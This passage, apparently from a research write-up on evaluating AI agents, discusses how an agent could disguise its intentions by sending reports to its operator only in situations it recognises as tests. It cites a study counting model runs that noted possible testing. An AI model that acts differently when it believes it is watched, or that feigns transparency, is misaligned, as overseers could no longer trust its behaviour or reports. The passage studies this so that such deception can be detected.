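Fixing the response in advance also makes it harder for an agent to disguise what it intends. An agent that wants to look as if it is merely keeping its operator informed has to keep sending reports even when the purchase is guaranteed and the reports gain it nothing. If it can tell which situations are tests, it needs to do this only in those. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found just 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly wrote that it might be under test, but they couldn't count the models that suspected it without writing it down. If the agent can't tell, it has to send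 the useless reports every time, though in the server model each one reduces its payoff by only 1.
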